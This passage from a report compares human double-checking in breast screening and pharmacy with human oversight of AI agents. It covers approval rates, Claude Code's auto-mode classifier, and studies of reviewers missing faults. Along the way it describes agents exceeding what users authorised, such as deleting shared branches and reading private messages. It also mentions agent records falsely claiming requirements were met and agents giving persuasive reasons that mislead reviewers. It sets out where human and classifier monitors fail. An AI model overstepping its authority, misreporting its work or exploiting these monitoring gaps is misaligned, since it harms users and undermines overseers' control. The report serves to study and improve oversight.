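Much of this gap exists because many interval cancers don't show on the earlier mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite studies in which experts re-examined the mammograms and saw highly suspicious signs in only 20–30% of cases. If a quarter of the 162 were visible, the first Dutch reader caught 83% of the visible cancers and the second caught 64% of the visible ones the first missed. On that assumption, the two readers' misses still overlap, but much less than when all 162 are counted.

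The figure from a Spanish programme is similar. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016) reports that, among 28,636 women, single reading detected 87.8% of cancers and double reading detected 94.8%. So the second reader caught 11 of the 19 cancers that the first had missed, or 58%.

The second Dutch reader also increased the number of healthy women recalled from 2,312 to 2,842. The second reader added about six and a half false alarms for each extra cancer found, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first reader. The extra invasive cancers were more often of the least aggressive grade, and some might never have harmed the patient.

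Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently if they knew nobody would check their work. If working alone made them more careful, these figures would overstate the benefit of a second reader.

### Seeing the first verdict

Only some English screening centres hide the first reader's verdict from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices using data on 1.1 million women from the same trial that supplied the data on fatigue. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the verdict was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader had passed the scan, seeing the verdict made no measurable difference, probably because about 95% of scans are passed, so a pass gives the second reader little information.

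English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a panel, so when a second reader goes along with a mistaken recall, the case usually misses the review that might have corrected it. Cancer detection was about the same whether or not the second reader could see the first reader's verdict. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study, in a programme with no such panel, where screening detected 83% of cancers when the first verdict was hidden and 76% when it was visible.

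The English comparison is hard to interpret because centres mostly chose their own policy. First readers recalled fewer women when the second reader couldn't see their verdict. Hiding the verdict can't have caused that, so the centres must have differed in other ways.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested second readers more directly. Four radiologists read mammograms from 220 women after a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI system, had marked suspicious areas. Across 1,760 readings, the first reader missed a cancer 52 times, and the second reader caught 20 of these. But second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, so the net gain was only seven. Second readers were more useful against false alarms, removing 193 of the first reader's 394 and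 adding 55 new ones.

Second readers were more willing to correct a mistake by the AI system than one by a colleague. They also corrected more of the first reader's errors when they knew whether a person or software had made the marks (19.1% against 13.6%).

An employer who wants a second check mainly to catch misses should therefore hide the first verdict from the second reviewer, and should not let that reviewer cancel a flag without someone else's agreement. Similarly, two nurses checking an injection should each work out the dose from the order before they compare answers.

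### Rechecking what the software approved

*The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studied a hospital centre in Guangxi, China, that mixes intravenous drugs. Software screened each prescription and rejected those it found unsuitable. In 2018, pharmacists found problems in 94 of the 39,798 prescriptions that the software had approved (0.24%). After the centre reorganised its work, they found problems in 400 of 39,810 (1.00%) in the year to May 2020.

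The centre made many changes at once. Pharmacists now reviewed approved prescriptions by hand as a regular step, and doctors had to submit most prescriptions a day ahead or within set hours, which gave the reviewers more time. Staff kept the software up to date, told doctors about their mistakes and analysed the errors every month. Four existing staff members formed a team that moved to wherever work was building up.

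Better software and feedback to doctors should both have left fewer problems for pharmacists to find. That they found four times as many suggests they were looking harder or had more time to look. Wrong dosing frequencies, for instance, rose from 2 to 45, and doctors are unlikely to have become that much worse at writing them. (The paper's significance test compares the mix of problems, not the overall rate, but a rise from 94 to 400 is far too large to be chance.)

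Nobody rechecked the prescriptions that the pharmacists passed, so the pharmacists' detection rate is unknown in both periods. It is also unclear how many of the 400 were false alarms. The result is still good evidence that problems remain after software approval, and that a hurried recheck finds only some of them.

The centre also introduced two-person checks for preparing and mixing the drugs, which pharmacists had previously done alone. The figures here count staff errors, so lower is better.

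| Stage | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting and labelling drugs | 226 (0.57%) | 87 (0.22%) |
| Mixing | 250 (0.64%) | 29 (0.07%) |
| Packing and delivery | 308 (0.79%) | 55 (0.14%) |

These are large falls, but they can't all be attributed to the second person. The centre also enlarged the print on labels, put look-alike drugs in distinctive boxes and made staff sign for each step so that managers could trace mistakes.

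### A different kind of reviewer

Software might make a better second reviewer than another person if it makes different mistakes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system flagged 25% of the interval cancers in a British dataset, all of which the human readers had not caught. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists.

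Software that checks the same picture as a person can still make the same mistakes. *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* (Lester, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a program trained to identify tablets from photographs of filled bottles. It was right for 99.1% of 65,274 images. In about two-thirds of the mistakes analysed, it chose a product with the same colour and shape as the right one. For example, the 30 mg and 40 mg tablets of one antidepressant are both round and blue, and differ only in size and one digit of the imprint. A tired pharmacist could easily confuse them too, so a barcode or a weight would be a more useful second check for such pairs.

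### One reader or two

A randomised trial in Sweden assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading of their scans. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The second radiologist could see the first's verdict, as is usual in Sweden.

Radiologists could see the score throughout. For scans that scored 8 or more, they first read the images unmarked and then looked again with suspicious areas marked. They were told to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the software had made an obvious mistake. Lång and colleagues' interim report shows how well the scores separated the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

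| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

About 7% of the women had 85% of the cancers that screening found. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 versus 83,231). The 44% refers to readings, not hours, and the suspicious scans probably take longer to read.

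*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Screening by one radiologist with AI, plus a second radiologist for the riskiest scans, detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. The false alarm rate was about 1.5% in both groups.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the group without AI, a difference of 76. Gommers and colleagues' rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of only 11, which could easily be chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been discovered within two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may save lives, but some might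 never have caused harm, and the trial can't yet show how many.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the routing, the scores and the marks. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when scores were low and miss fewer cancers when scores were high, much as the prevalence of faults shifts a reviewer's threshold. Another trial could route scans in the same way but hide the scores.

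### Sixteen seconds for a normal scan

In Germany, two radiologists still read every screening mammogram. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women whose radiologists could choose, scan by scan, whether to use AI. The software tagged more than half of the scans, those it rated least suspicious, as normal. It also had a "safety net" that warned radiologists when they had just passed a scan it rated highly suspicious. They could then change their verdict or reject the warning.

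Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those with a safety-net warning. The researchers couldn't measure reading times without AI, so it is unclear how much the normal tag sped up reading. Scans with nothing suspicious in them are presumably quick to read anyway.

The AI group had an adjusted detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the control group, and slightly fewer recalls. The adjustment accounts for which radiologists used AI and on which scans. This matters because some radiologists used the AI viewer for the scans tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the rest. Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the AI software.

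The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses that Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed, although the other reader might have flagged some of them. Radiologists rejected about half of the warnings they saw, and only follow-up will show how many of the women whose warnings were rejected had cancer.

The normal tag could have made radiologists careless. The study allows a rough test of this because the software also classified the control group's scans without showing radiologists the result.

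| Scans that the software classed as normal | Tag visible to at least one reader | Tag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent for discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 10,000 scans | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists who could see the tag found cancer a little over half as often as those who could not, a difference only slightly larger than chance would readily produce. But they sent the same share of scans for discussion, so they don't seem to have been clearing scans without checking them properly. Radiologists also chose which viewer to use, and some may have opened worrying scans in the older one. Even if the tag caused the whole difference, it would have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the extra cancers found through the safety net.

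Reading the scans tagged as normal also took far more time per cancer than reading the rest. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, reading each tagged scan twice would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers. The same calculation for the remaining scans gives less than two and a half hours per cancer.

### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when the evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with advice the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the advice themselves, and it was correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

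| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Part of each gap exists because correct advice helped. The radiologists also had to choose the exact category on a standard scale of suspicion, and picking a neighbouring category doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures don't apply directly to practice because the system was simulated.

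In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten experienced British readers assess 60 cases unaided, then assess them again six weeks later with prompts from a real AI system. The researchers chose many cases that the software got wrong. On the 14 cancers it had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the prompts.

When the AI gave wrong prompts on healthy women, readers still correctly cleared more of these women with AI (39%) than without it (21%). In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software marked three areas on a normal mammogram but scored them only 10% to 35% for suspicion. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious there unaided, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

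In other recent experiments, wrong advice also swayed readers, but by varying amounts. Readers in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in the brain. When software marked a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers did not change. The British readers had a median of 14 years' experience, so experience may protect better against a false mark than against a missing one.

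Prompts direct reviewers' attention, which helps when the prompts are correct and harms when they are wrong. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a study in which 12 radiologists read more accurately with AI, and eye-tracking showed that they spent longer looking at areas with real lesions.

### What the software has to be good at

A reviewer who is biased toward agreeing with the software can miss faults they would have caught alone, but only those the software passes. The software helps only when it flags faults the reviewer would have missed. Whether pre-screening catches more faults therefore depends more on the balance between these two groups than on the software's overall accuracy.

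According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies of the software used in the Swedish trial found that it gave its top score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers that screening had detected and 45% of interval cancers. If those rates applied to the trial's ordinary double-reading group, about 30 of the 262 detected cancers would have scored below 10, and about 42 of the 93 interval cancers would have scored 10.

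In the British experiment, when the software failed to mark cancers, readers missed nearly half of those they would otherwise have found. At that rate, Swedish radiologists would miss about 14 of the 30, and would have to find a third of the 42 to make up for it. The real loss is probably smaller, because the software can also mark scans that score 8 or 9. A company that sorts an AI agent's actions by risk would need the same two numbers, and can get them only by testing reviewers and software on the same known faults.

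Sorting also makes faults rarer in the low-risk pile, where people are then more likely to miss them. Leaving that pile unread saves the most work, and in Eisemann and colleagues' simulation it would have lowered cancer detection only slightly. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI if radiologists had skipped every scan tagged normal, compared with 17.6% higher when they read them all.

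That doesn't hold for every disease. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, no eye specialist looked at the images that software had cleared. Detection held up for blocked veins in the retina but fell for diabetic eye disease and macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. Setting the software to clear fewer images recovered some of the lost detection for diabetic eye disease with little extra reading, but it recovered little for macular degeneration, even though specialists had to read many more images. Several of the missed cases looked unusual or overlapped with other conditions, so the paper suggests sending people the images that the software is unsure about, or some of those it only narrowly cleared.

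## How well do people catch the mistakes of AI agents?

When software escalates an AI agent's action to a person, the person still has to notice any fault in it. In four experiments from 2026, people caught between 14% and 60% of the faults. The lowest figure comes from the experiment where faults were rarest, with one dangerous command in a session of otherwise ordinary ones.

### Four ways to check an agent

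Some agents stop before an action and ask a person to allow or refuse it. This most closely resembles a pharmacist's check, because the action doesn't happen until someone approves it. Other agents finish the task and leave a record of their steps, often with screenshots and written reasons, and the person decides whether to trust the result. Programmers usually review an agent's finished code before it becomes part of a product. A person can also watch the agent work and interrupt if something looks wrong.

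A person who approves actions one by one can prevent harm but sees only one step at a time. Someone who reviews the full record afterwards can see how the steps fit together, but can't stop an email that has already been sent. Someone watching live is much like Mackworth's observers, because the steps go by whether or not anyone is looking. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers, 12 of them from one company. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live watching optional and later review easier.

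### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Neither figure is a detection rate, because Anthropic has not said how many of the actions users should have refused. The share they refused depends on three things:

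share refused = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

Very different reviewers can therefore refuse the same 7% of actions. The numbers below are invented.

| Actions that should be refused | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 90% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 1% | 90% | 6.2% | 7% |
| 1% | 10% | 7.0% | 7% |

The reviewer in the last row refuses bad actions only slightly more often than good ones, which is little better than guessing. A real user may also refuse a harmless command because they have changed their mind or prefer another approach.

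The 97% approval rate may mean that many users click through by reflex, as Anthropic thinks, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were fine. Better models, less careful users or a different mix of prompts could each explain the rise from 93%. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, so they are willing to object to some things. But it is easier to have an opinion about a plan than about a shell command, and many of those rejections are probably requests for a different design.

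The approval figures also leave out actions that users had exempted from approval. In June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

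More experienced users give AI agents more control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Growing trust may not explain the whole increase. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the report in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

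Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users replacing step-by-step approval with monitoring. This is plausible, but someone who approves every step can stop the agent at a prompt and has less need to interrupt it. It is also unclear whether most interruptions caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

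Many users no longer approve each action an agent takes. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) allows or blocks most risky actions. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user.

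### One dangerous command

To compare people with this classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a specially built environment, approving permission prompts as they went. Once in each session, the text of a prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

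The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline was far steeper than in breast screening, where the estimated detection rate fell by less than a tenth over 200 cases. Habit or fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous commands at random points in the session, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

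Adding a tester to the classifier would hardly have helped, raising the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If they had caught the same share of these as of the commands it blocked, they would have caught about 17. So the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

The testers had little reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs, so developers may do better with their own files. Anthropic also sells the product that did best in the comparison, and it did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals, so the 13.6% figure suggests that permission prompts are not much of a safeguard for someone who is busy with other work.

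Data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and in some "manual" sessions a broad rule may have let the harmful command run without showing anyone a prompt.

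### Eighteen errands

People did much better when faults were common and they had nothing else to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

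The 34 people who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of the seven and refused about 6% of the necessary actions. They spent around eight seconds on each decision. Their detection rate varied a lot from action to action.

| Action beyond the task | Share who blocked it |
|---|---|
| Posting publicly that the user is travelling | 79% |
| Buying a $25 lounge pass | 68% |
| Reading private messages | 65% |
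| Reading recent bank transactions | 65% |
| Phoning the airport to confirm the flight | 12% |

Nobody had asked the assistant to phone the airport, but many people would be glad if it did. Without that action, the detection rate is 68%. People who seemed to miss overreach may therefore sometimes have been accepting help they had not thought to request.

Another group saw only ten of the actions, because a model had already approved eight harmless ones. Seven of the ten were overreach, but the group blocked no more of it (53.9%), so fewer prompts and a higher share of faults didn't measurably improve their judgment. A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data. Most of these rules just required the assistant to ask. When it did ask, the group approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action one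 by one. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so assignment was not fully random.

### Reading the record

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers ran three studies of people checking an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

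In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out whether a family should buy annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Half of those participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants could have seen that the price was an estimate in the record of the agent's steps, but they found the record long and repetitive.

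For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and asked people whether finished answers were correct.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short explanation linked to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

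The checklist's apparent lead is weak evidence, because each display came with different questions and only three answers separated one display from the next. Participants' accounts of their mistakes are more informative. Many said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it can show a sensible sequence of steps even when the agent carried out one of them badly.

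The third study compared the standard display with a new one that combined the checklist and the full record. Each person judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong, and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
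| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. The researchers suspect this confidence came from the rows of green ticks, which appeared whenever the agent's own record said it had met a requirement, even if it hadn't. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. But it does show that people with almost four minutes per answer, a web browser and no other work can still miss nearly half of the errors.

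### Code that passes its tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, as they used an agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct for two functions. For another two, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. For the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as a mistake in an unusual case. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or rewrite the code themselves.

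Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. This slightly understates how many they noticed, because they may have seen some defects but failed to fix them. The share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of defects could easily have produced a very different average. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

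In 79% of the cases where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so confidence was a poor warning of missed defects. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so an employer couldn't expect the same detection rate from making everyone wait ten minutes.

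The participants also went longer without typing when they caught a defect. A company that uses keystrokes to measure whether reviewers are working might therefore give lower ratings to those who pause to think.

A visible failure seems to have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. The effect of practice bursts in visual search also wore off quickly. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the resolution rate then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the gain, but the result is encouraging for anyone who can tell reviewers what they missed.

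These were short functions in a laboratory. Nobody seems to have published how long developers spend reviewing agents' code in ordinary work, or how many defects they miss. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business customers' teams submit about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes ready to merge), but that doesn't measure whether the code works.

### Watching with a finger on the pause button

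In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight tasks themselves on websites designed to manipulate them, with tricks such as a pre-ticked box that shared their data. They also watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing eight other tasks. They could pause the video, let it continue to show approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

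The paper's table shows that people avoided manipulation more often when supervising an agent in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two, although its text reports an improvement in 14. Much of the improvement came from Operator itself. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, supervisors avoided the trick between 25% and 82% of the time.

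Supervisors often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, even though they hadn't identified the manipulation. They also looked mainly at what the agent had selected, and several participants admitted that they had never looked at the other products on the page. When supervising, they reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, slightly more than the 59% when they did the tasks themselves.

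### Comparing the detection rates

| | Who reviewed what | Faulty share | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers, permission prompts | One per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programmers, code that passed its checks | 50% | 39% | Not reported |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Technology workers, answers with a full record | 50% | 54% | 4% |
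| Yan | Non-developers, every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |

People caught the smallest share of faults where faults were rarest, as airport and mammography research would predict. The experiments also differ in the people, the stakes and the difficulty of the faults, so the 14% can't be attributed to rarity alone. But in three of the experiments, about 40% to 50% of the items were faulty. An agent with that many faults would not stay in use for long, and reviewers of a good agent would probably catch a smaller share of faults than people did in these experiments.

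### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who leave work to an agent get less practice at it and lose track of what is going on, so they are less able to step in when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training could favour agents that are easy to approve over agents that are right.

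The paper presents no new experiment. Its evidence comes mostly from earlier automation, chatbots and decision aids, including findings on automation bias and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. It also cites developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper presents the training loop as a hypothesis.

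Anthropic's testers now provide some direct evidence of fatigue within a session, but there is much less evidence of a gradual loss of skill. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents were no worse at catching silent defects, although 36 people are too few to rule out an effect. Their results do suggest how skill could be lost. Advanced programmers fixed over three times the share of defects that beginners did, so a generation that never learned to program without an agent might make poor reviewers.

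Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act. The programming experiment, in which participants improved after feedback, supports the objection better than the search engine comparison does. But those participants soon learned which of their solutions had failed, and in ordinary work a defect may go unnoticed for months.

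The paper suggests that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, review related actions as a batch, and regularly do some of the work without AI. It also suggests that employers plant known errors, schedule breaks and stop rewarding sheer output. Most of these proposals come from research on other kinds of work and some are new, but the paper tests none of them on people reviewing agents. Support from older jobs is uneven. Planting errors raised detection in several visual search experiments, while breaks have had little measurable effect on accuracy.

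### Wrong in context

A pharmacist can compare a tablet with its label, but an agent's action may be wrong only because of what happened earlier or what the user meant. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" and deleted them from a shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Either command would look routine to a reviewer who saw only that command.

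Software also misses agents' mistakes. An earlier version of the auto mode classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

Agents can also make mistakes long before the effects are visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible another two-thirds of the run later. In one example from outside that sample, an agent that needed to contact a colleague called Alex Turner renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and then waited 81 turns for a reply. A person approving each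 step might have questioned the renaming, but would have had no reason to question any particular wait.

In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred, so a careful reader of the whole record could have found it. A person might not spot it as readily as a model that read every line.

Reviewers in older jobs also need context, though the problem is milder there. Radiologists need earlier scans, and moderators need the conversation around a post. The finding that reviewers do worse without context should therefore apply to AI agents too, and it matters most for remote staff. A developer who uses Claude Code knows what they asked for, but a hired reviewer needs the user's request and the task history to judge whether an action matches what the user wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed and surveyed software practitioners,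 found that people care about this match, as well as whether they can undo an action and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. None of the experiments here tested someone clearing a queue of actions from many users' agents. The closest case is Anthropic's testers, who were working on a project that wasn't theirs.

### Persuasion, speed and new releases

Unlike a blister pack, an AI agent can explain its work, and its explanation may mislead a reviewer. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its classifier checks an action, because a model can write persuasive reasons for doing the wrong thing, such as that the user had already approved it. The classifier was worse at catching overreach when it was also given the agent's messages and the results of its actions. Human reviewers usually see the explanations, and the people in the Microsoft studies who accepted wrong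 answers because the steps sounded logical may have been misled in a similar way. Reviewers could guard against this by looking at the request and the action before reading the agent's explanation, much as a pharmacist on a video link can look up the order independently.

Agents also work faster than people can read. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, during which the agent may read files, run commands and edit code. People in the third Microsoft study needed nearly four minutes to judge one finished answer. The mammography evidence therefore applies best to approvals and later review, where people can take their time. The radar and clock experiments apply best to live watching.

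A pharmacist's knowledge of which drugs people mix up stays useful for years, but AI agents may make different mistakes after every release. Even within the Microsoft project, the model changed from OpenAI's GPT-4o in the second study to GPT-5 in the third. A reviewer who has learned to distrust one agent's arithmetic may keep checking the sums when its successor fails at something else. A detection rate measured on one model may also not hold for the next.

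### Undoing and testing

Many of an agent's actions are easier to fix than a wrongly dispensed drug. Version control software, for example, lets a developer inspect a change to a file and reverse it. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model made that estimate with limited information about each customer's system, but even if the true share were several times higher, reviewers could spend much more time on these actions than on the rest.

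Undoing an agent's action helps only if someone notices the mistake, and even then it may not be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent had a faulty plan or policy that it would have followed again.

Automatic tests are the biggest advantage that reviewing code has over reading scans. Developers can run a program thousands of times before anyone reads it, and radiologists have no equivalent check for a mammogram. Tests catch faults that reviewers would otherwise have to find, and fatigue doesn't affect them. Reviewers are left with the faults the tests didn't cover, in code marked as passing. Better tests should reduce the number of defects that reach users, but they could also lower reviewers' detection rate, because the remaining faults will be rarer and harder to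 see.

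## How many reviewers do AI agents need, and how should the work be arranged?

A company with limited hours to review its agents' actions can give every action a few seconds or a small share of them a few minutes. The choice affects how many reviewers it needs and how many faults they stop. Many agent systems still rely heavily on people. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

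### From actions to people

The number of reviewers depends on four quantities:

reviewers = actions per day × share escalated × seconds per review ÷ productive seconds per reviewer

Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day and each reviewer has six productive hours, or 21,600 seconds, excluding breaks, meetings and training.

| Actions reviewed | Seconds per review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
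| All 200,000 | 20 | 185 |
| All 200,000 | 120 | 1,111 |
| 2% of them (4,000) | 120 | 22 |

The Indian moderators had about twenty seconds for each post. People in the third Microsoft study took roughly four minutes to judge a finished answer, so even the slower pace of two minutes may be too fast for some actions. If a person spent two minutes checking after every ten actions, the company would need 111 reviewers.

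The company can't simply decide to escalate 2%, because the share also depends on the software that sorts the actions:

share escalated = prevalence × sorter's detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × sorter's false alarm rate

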